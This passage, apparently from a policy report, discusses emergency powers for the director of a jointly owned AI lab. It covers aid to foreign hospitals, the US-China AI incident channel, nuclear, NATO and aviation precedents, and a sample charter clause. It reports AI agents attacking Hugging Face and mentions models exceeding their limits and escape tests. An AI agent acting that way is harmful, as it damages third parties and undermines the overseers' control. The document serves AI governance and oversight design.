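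Giving every council representative the technical details before a vote could make this worse. The council should decide whether the lab may help, whom and on what terms. The lab should send its findings straight to the people who can repair the software, and the council can read them after the repair.

#### Asking the affected state

The lab doesn't need a foreign government's permission to study code that anyone can download. But before it tests a hospital's live network, it should have a written request from the hospital that lists the systems it may touch. If the hospital is public or the systems are critical to the country, the national government should agree too.

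A government might refuse the lab's help because it doesn't want foreigners to see how weak its hospitals' defences are. The lab could still send a warning and anything it had learned from public code. It shouldn't enter a hospital's network without permission, even if the director is sure that this would save lives, because the hospital's staff might mistake the lab's model for another attacker and the government might treat it as one.

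Naming the system behind the attack also has political consequences. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later. So a director who accuses a foreign developer on the first night could easily be wrong. Victims can usually defend themselves without knowing who built the agents, so the director's warning should describe the attack and leave any public accusation to the member states.

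#### Choosing whom to help

The lab may not have enough staff or processors to help everyone. If the director starts with hospitals in the member states, other countries will see favouritism. If the worst-hit hospitals are abroad and get help first, ministers will have to explain to voters why a lab they paid for put other countries ahead of them. Anthropic could make such choices as a private company, but in a joint lab they are foreign policy, which is a reason to leave them to the council even if the director would choose well.

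Refusing to help is also a political act. A state whose hospitals failed while the lab's model sat unused would have good reason to blame the lab's owners. The council therefore needs a short deadline for answering a request, and each government should have to record its vote.

### The US-China incident channel

A warning is most useful if it reaches someone who can stop the attacking system, usually its developer. But a developer in a rival country may not answer or may deny that anything is wrong. Governments then have to talk to each other, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for this.

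Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also created a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

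The announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 3 October, the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose.

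#### What would trigger a warning

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's test would require a government to send a warning soon after a break-in, while Chan's might delay the warning until patients were in danger but would lead to far fewer warnings about minor incidents.

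Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel could remain useful during tensions, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A warning can reveal what the sender can detect, so either side may have reason to stay silent.

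#### Its state in December 2026

The channel was still a plan in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and a VOA report that month described it as not yet operational. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington, announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Neither outlet reported that the channel had opened.

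Military contacts between the two countries are a second route, and may also indicate how long such arrangements take. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the September agreement also covered faster work on military crisis communications. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss them. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because US officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days of that report.

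Even a working channel between the US and China would be of limited use to a joint lab based elsewhere. To use it, the director of a European lab who traced an attack to a Chinese system would have to ask a member government to contact Washington, which would then decide whether to warn Beijing. Alternatively, a member government could contact Beijing directly, and the director could call the developer. The lab should collect night-time phone numbers for the major developers' security teams in advance.

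## Ways to write an exception into the rule

In an emergency, such as an intrusion into the lab's network or an attack on hospitals abroad, a director might have a model that could help but that the rule forbids them to switch on. Drafters have at least six ways to handle this, from allowing no exception to letting the director do whatever the emergency seems to require. Nuclear regulators, a military alliance and aviation authorities have tried most of them.

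### A closed list

The simplest form lets the director order the four stops and nothing else. If weights leave the lab or an unapproved model starts work, somebody has broken the charter. An auditor can confirm this from the access records without having to decide whether the emergency was real. The lab needs only those records and the director's stop orders.

US nuclear plants once worked under something close to a closed list. Each plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which set detailed limits on how staff may run the reactor. The regulations had no clause letting staff depart from these limits in an emergency. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed such a clause in 1982 and adopted it the following year.

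A cautious nuclear regulator gave up the closed list, which counts against it. But a closed list is safer for a lab than for a power station, as long as the danger is on the lab's own machines. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling it and may need to break a rule to do so, whereas a lab can cut the power to its processors and leave them off.

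Limiting the director to protective and reversible actions fails when the danger is outside the lab or thieves already have the weights. The limit also gives the director a reason to stretch the definitions, for example by calling a deployment a test.

### A closed list with power to prepare

In June 2015, NATO's defence ministers authorised the alliance's top military commander to take steps just short of deploying troops. In *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*, Secretary General Stoltenberg (2015) announced that the commander could now "alert, stage and prepare our troops" before the political decision. Previously, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces, he had to go through a cumbersome approval process even to stage them.

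The new power let him send a rapid-reaction force to the nearest airfield. The planes could take off only after the North Atlantic Council agreed, and the council decides by consensus (NATO, 2011).

The force typically needed about five days to get ready, or 48 hours if commanders had raised its readiness after signs of trouble. In an unexpected crisis, the new power might save a couple of days because the troops could mobilise while the politicians met. But an analyst quoted by the Atlantic Council thought the power would be meaningless unless politicians also made decisions faster. He expected Russia to choose threats serious enough to alarm one ally but too small to unite them all.

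NATO has since adopted a new military strategy and force model, according to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels. The 2015 arrangement is still a useful model for a charter, whether or not the alliance still works that way.

While the council deliberates, a lab director with this power could reserve processors, set up isolated machines, copy logs, check the backups and brief the council's technical staff. If the preparations take six hours and the council takes twelve to decide, the defensive model can start after twelve hours instead of eighteen. The director's order would list each step so that staff could undo them all if the council refused.

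Preparing can turn into acting. A model that staff have loaded onto live machines and given credentials is one command away from running, while troops at an airfield still have to board a plane and fly somewhere. The model's weights are also readable at that point, and an intruder may be in the network. The charter should therefore exclude decrypting the weights and issuing new permissions from the power to prepare.

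### Advance approval of named uses

The council can also approve a defensive use of a model before any emergency. The approval would name the model, its task, the systems it may touch and how long it may run. The director then decides only when to start it.

The nearest parallel is NATO's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The alliance activated its defence plans on 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, and sent parts of its response force to its eastern members. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Activates Response Force; Austin Calls on Allies to Increase Contributions*, the alliance activated about a third of the force, including some 7,000 US troops. In a statement printed in the Kaiserslautern American, the alliance's military headquarters referred to response plans the council had approved and said this was the first time the force had been used for deterrence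 and defence.

The comparison is loose, because NATO's council takes all of the alliance's decisions and so presumably agreed to activate the plans too. Because the plans already existed, NATO did not have to design a response from scratch on the day of an invasion. A joint lab could go further and let its director decide when to activate its plans.

Advance approval leaves a better record than the other five forms. Anyone can compare what the model did with a text that the council voted on when nobody was under pressure. It fails if the emergency doesn't match the text, or if the council approved a model that has since become too weak for the task. The council may also make its approvals vaguer over the years to save trouble, until "defending the network" covers almost anything. An expiry date helps with both outdated and vague approvals, and so does a rule that the approval lapses when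 the lab retrains the model.

### A second approver

The clause that the NRC adopted in 1983 is the most carefully worded exception of the six. The current text is in section 50.54, paragraphs (x) and (y), of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. In an emergency, a plant may take "reasonable action" that departs from its licence if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and there is no "immediately apparent" action within the licence that would protect the public about as well. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

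NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft for public comment, explains that paragraph (y) sets the lowest rank that may take the decision. It doesn't require two signatures, though people sometimes interpret it that way. If someone more senior is available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement.

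The confusion came from a template for nuclear plants' security plans, which required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that plants could require approval from both people but didn't have to. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008) dates the final version to 29 October.

If a charter required approval by the lab's head of security "as a minimum", the director could act alone, because the director outranks the head of security and could give the approval. A drafter who wants two people to agree has to require approval from two people, at least one of whom doesn't work for the director.

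The reporting rules are much better than the approval rule. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a plant to notify the NRC within an hour of departing from its technical specifications. While the event continues, staff must report how well their measures are working and anything about the plant's behaviour that they don't understand. The plant must also submit a written event report. These duties apply to every departure, whether or not anyone asks about it.

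The NRC has a separate procedure for less urgent cases. If obeying the licence would force a plant to shut down with no benefit to safety, its operator can ask the NRC not to enforce the requirement. The regulator then acts as a kind of emergency panel. A joint lab could also separate urgent from less urgent cases, but even a quick deployment there is risky enough to justify asking the panel first.

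eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the exception in the newer rules for commercial reactors, so the regulator evidently still wants it after four decades. That is some evidence that plants haven't abused it badly, though it doesn't show how often they got the decision right.

Paragraph (dd) of the same regulations lets a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency, when this is immediately needed for objectives that the national command authority has set. Congress can establish such an emergency by law, or the president by order. The host state of a jointly owned lab might ask for a similar exception, but the other members would have good reason to refuse, because it would let one government decide when the limit on the director's powers applies.

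A second approver can also fail in more ordinary ways, such as being asleep or agreeing to everything because only the director's staff have briefed them.

### An open power defined by its purpose

Pilots have the widest power of the six. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A ship's master has comparable authority at sea.

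A pilot who uses the emergency exception has to send a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requests one, so there is little written record. A pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

Letting pilots break rules in an emergency works for reasons that mostly don't apply to a lab. A pilot with a burning engine may have only seconds to decide, and is on board to suffer the consequences of a bad decision. The deviation ends when the plane lands, and investigators can usually tell afterwards whether the engine was on fire. A director who sends weights to a friendly ministry risks only their job, the transfer can't be undone, and people may never find out whether it was necessary.

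The phrase "to the extent required" lets reviewers criticise excess, but only afterwards. Defining a director's power by its purpose would amount to the purpose test, which excludes almost nothing. Such a definition makes sense for a power to stop things, because a charter can't list every action that stopping them might require.

### Breaking the rule and asking for ratification

The last form keeps the rule absolute and accepts that a director may break it. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) proposed this for democracies facing violent crises. He argued that both usual approaches fail, because governments that are frightened enough ignore a law that makes no allowance for emergencies, while under a flexible law emergency powers spread into ordinary life and stay there.

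Gross supports the second claim with examples from several countries. Until the early 1970s, Israel's government made sparing use of one power to issue emergency regulations, mainly for security. From 1974 it used the power almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Israel had also inherited a separate set of emergency regulations from British rule. Menachem Begin called these tyrannical and immoral in 1951, when he led the opposition. His own government later reformed them in part, but maintained that the country could not give up special measures.

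Gross wants the prohibition to stay in place even in the worst case. In his example, a prisoner has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall and will reveal its location only under torture, and Gross thinks the law should still forbid torture. An official who breaks that law must admit it openly, and the public then decides whether to ratify the act or punish it. Gross argues that because officials can't know the verdict in advance, breaking the law stays risky for them and they will do it only in extreme cases.

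In a joint lab, a director who deployed a forbidden model would report it to the council at once and offer to resign. The confession, debate and vote would leave an unusually frank record, but if the director hid the deployment, the only evidence would be any traces in the access logs.

Ratifying breaches afterward causes more serious problems in a lab. The council can't reverse the publication of weights, even if it forgives the director. It would tend to judge by results, so a reckless deployment that happened to work would probably be ratified and encourage the next one. Ratification would also make it harder for engineers to refuse a forbidden order, because an engineer who knows the council sometimes forgives breaches has to guess whether it will forgive this one.

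No drafter can rule out this kind of exception, since any director can break a rule and hope to be forgiven. The practical choice is whether to mention ratification in the charter. A clause offering it would look like permission to break the rule, which is what Gross wanted to avoid.

### The hard cases under each form

The table applies each form to the two hard cases. In both, the council hasn't approved the lab's best model for general use.

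| Form | Can the model work on the lab's live systems tonight? | Can the lab use it for a hospital abroad tonight? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | No | No |
| Power to prepare | No, but staff can have everything ready for the vote | No, but staff can collect the hospital's written request and logs |
| Advance approval | Only if the council has approved this model for this task | Only if the council has also settled whom the lab may help |
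| Second approver | Yes, if the approver agrees | Yes, if the approver agrees and the charter covers harm outside the lab |
| Open power | Yes | Yes |
| Breach and ratification | Not lawfully | Not lawfully |

### Director, panel or council

An invented example shows how much the choice of decision-maker can matter. An attack on the lab does 10 units of harm an hour until a defensive AI system starts, which ends the attack at once. Deploying the system wrongly does 1,000 units of harm, for instance because it destroys data or turns out to be working for the intruder. The director can decide immediately, a panel needs 45 minutes and the council needs 12 hours, but slower decision-makers make fewer mistakes.

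| Who decides | Loss while waiting | Chance of a wrong deployment | Expected loss from error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Panel | 7.5 | 3% | 30 | 37.5 |
| Council | 120 | 2% | 20 | 140 |

The panel does best by a wide margin. Its expected loss from error is 70 units lower than the director's, but it takes 0.75 hours longer, so the director is the better choice only if the attack does more than about 93 units of damage an hour (70 ÷ 0.75). The council lowers the expected loss by another 10 units but takes 11.25 hours longer than the panel, so it is better than the panel only if the attack does less than about 0.9 units of damage an hour.

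Without a panel, letting the director decide is better than waiting for the council whenever the attack does more than about 6.7 units of damage an hour (80 ÷ 12). So a lab with only a director and a slow council has a reasonable argument for letting the director deploy alone. Setting up a panel makes that argument much weaker.

The panel doesn't have to be especially fast or accurate to beat the director. If it takes 45 minutes, its error rate only has to be below 9.25 percent, and with an error rate of 3 percent it could take up to seven hours. The delegated committees in the blockchain study typically needed 60 to 90 minutes, and at 90 minutes the panel's total would rise only to 45.

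The cost of a wrong deployment matters more. The next table changes that cost and leaves everything else as it was.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Director | Panel | Council | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.5 | 122 | Director, barely |
| 1,000 | 100 | 37.5 | 140 | Panel |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 307.5 | 320 | Panel, barely |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,007.5 | 2,120 | Council |

A cost of 100 might fit running a model that only reads copied logs on isolated machines, and 100,000 might fit publishing a model's weights. So one charter can reasonably assign different actions to different decision-makers, and an exception for deployment doesn't have to cover release.

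All the error rates are guesses, and the example leaves out the opposite mistake of refusing a deployment that would have helped. If the panel hears only the director's account, it will repeat many of the director's errors. The assumption of steady damage is also wrong for theft, where the whole loss may come in the first 15 minutes. In that case even the panel is too slow, and the defensive system probably is too, so the lockdown is the only option left.

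### A sample clause

The invented clause below combines a closed list with power to prepare, advance approval and an exception that needs a panel.

1. *Trigger.* The director may use this article if credible evidence suggests that someone is attacking the lab, or that one of its models is exceeding its approved limits or gaining a dangerous capability, and if waiting for the council could allow serious harm.
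2. *Permitted actions.* The director may pause the training, testing or use of any model, isolate it, revoke access, and lock down systems and buildings. Every order must be protective and reversible and may affect only the lab's own systems. The director may prepare for a council decision, provided that nobody decrypts weights or gains a permission. The director may also activate any defensive use that the council has approved in the annex.
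3. *Exclusions.* The director may not release or transfer a model, or destroy the last usable copy of its weights. The director may not deploy a model except under paragraph 2 or 4. No order may remove the access of the overseers named in the annex.
4. *Exception.* Two of the three members of the emergency panel may approve a deployment on the lab's own systems if it is urgently needed to protect them and no permitted action would clearly do the job. The approval must name the model, the task and the systems, and it ends after 48 hours unless the council extends it. No panel member may report to the director, and no two may come from the same state.
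5. *Notice.* Within one hour of any order or panel approval, the director must send every member state a written notice of the danger, the action taken and the conditions for ending it. A full report must follow within 30 days.
6. *Restart.* An order lasts up to 14 days, and only the council may extend it or end it early. The director may lift it within 24 hours after a false alarm if an independent reviewer agrees in writing. If the council has not voted after 14 days, the order continues until the panel decides.

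The director needs only credible evidence of a danger to invoke the article, because it mostly lets the director stop things, and waiting for certainty would often mean acting too late. The danger must be to the lab or come from its own models. National objectives are not grounds for invoking the article, so the host state can't use it for its own purposes.

The permitted actions are limited to the lab's own systems, which rules out counterattacks. They don't include warnings to outsiders, because those need no emergency power. The council can use the annex to approve monitors, response roles and escape tests in advance, and a lab that keeps the annex up to date should rarely need the exception.

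The exclusion for the "last usable copy" lets staff erase spare copies during an attack but stops the director from destroying the only backup or its key. The article doesn't mention ratification, so the council can still forgive a breach, but no text lets the director count on it.

The exception borrows both conditions of the nuclear rule. The second requires the panel to ask whether switching the machines off would be enough, and in a research lab it often would be. Only two of three votes are needed, in case one member can't be reached. If the council doesn't vote in time, a deployment ends but a pause continues, so a missed deadline always leaves the lab's models able to do less.

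This exception doesn't help the hospital abroad, which has to wait for the council. A drafter who finds that unacceptable could let the panel approve work for any victim who has asked in writing, as long as the model stays on the lab's machines. The member states would then have to accept that two people might make a foreign policy decision for all of them.

The one-hour notice also comes from the nuclear rule. The first notice can be brief and should leave out detection methods. Unlike a pilot, the director has to report even if no one asks.

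The 14-day limit guards against indefinite pauses, and the independent reviewer guards against premature restarts. A stricter rule could omit the 24-hour provision, but the council would then have to vote after every pause caused by a faulty sensor.
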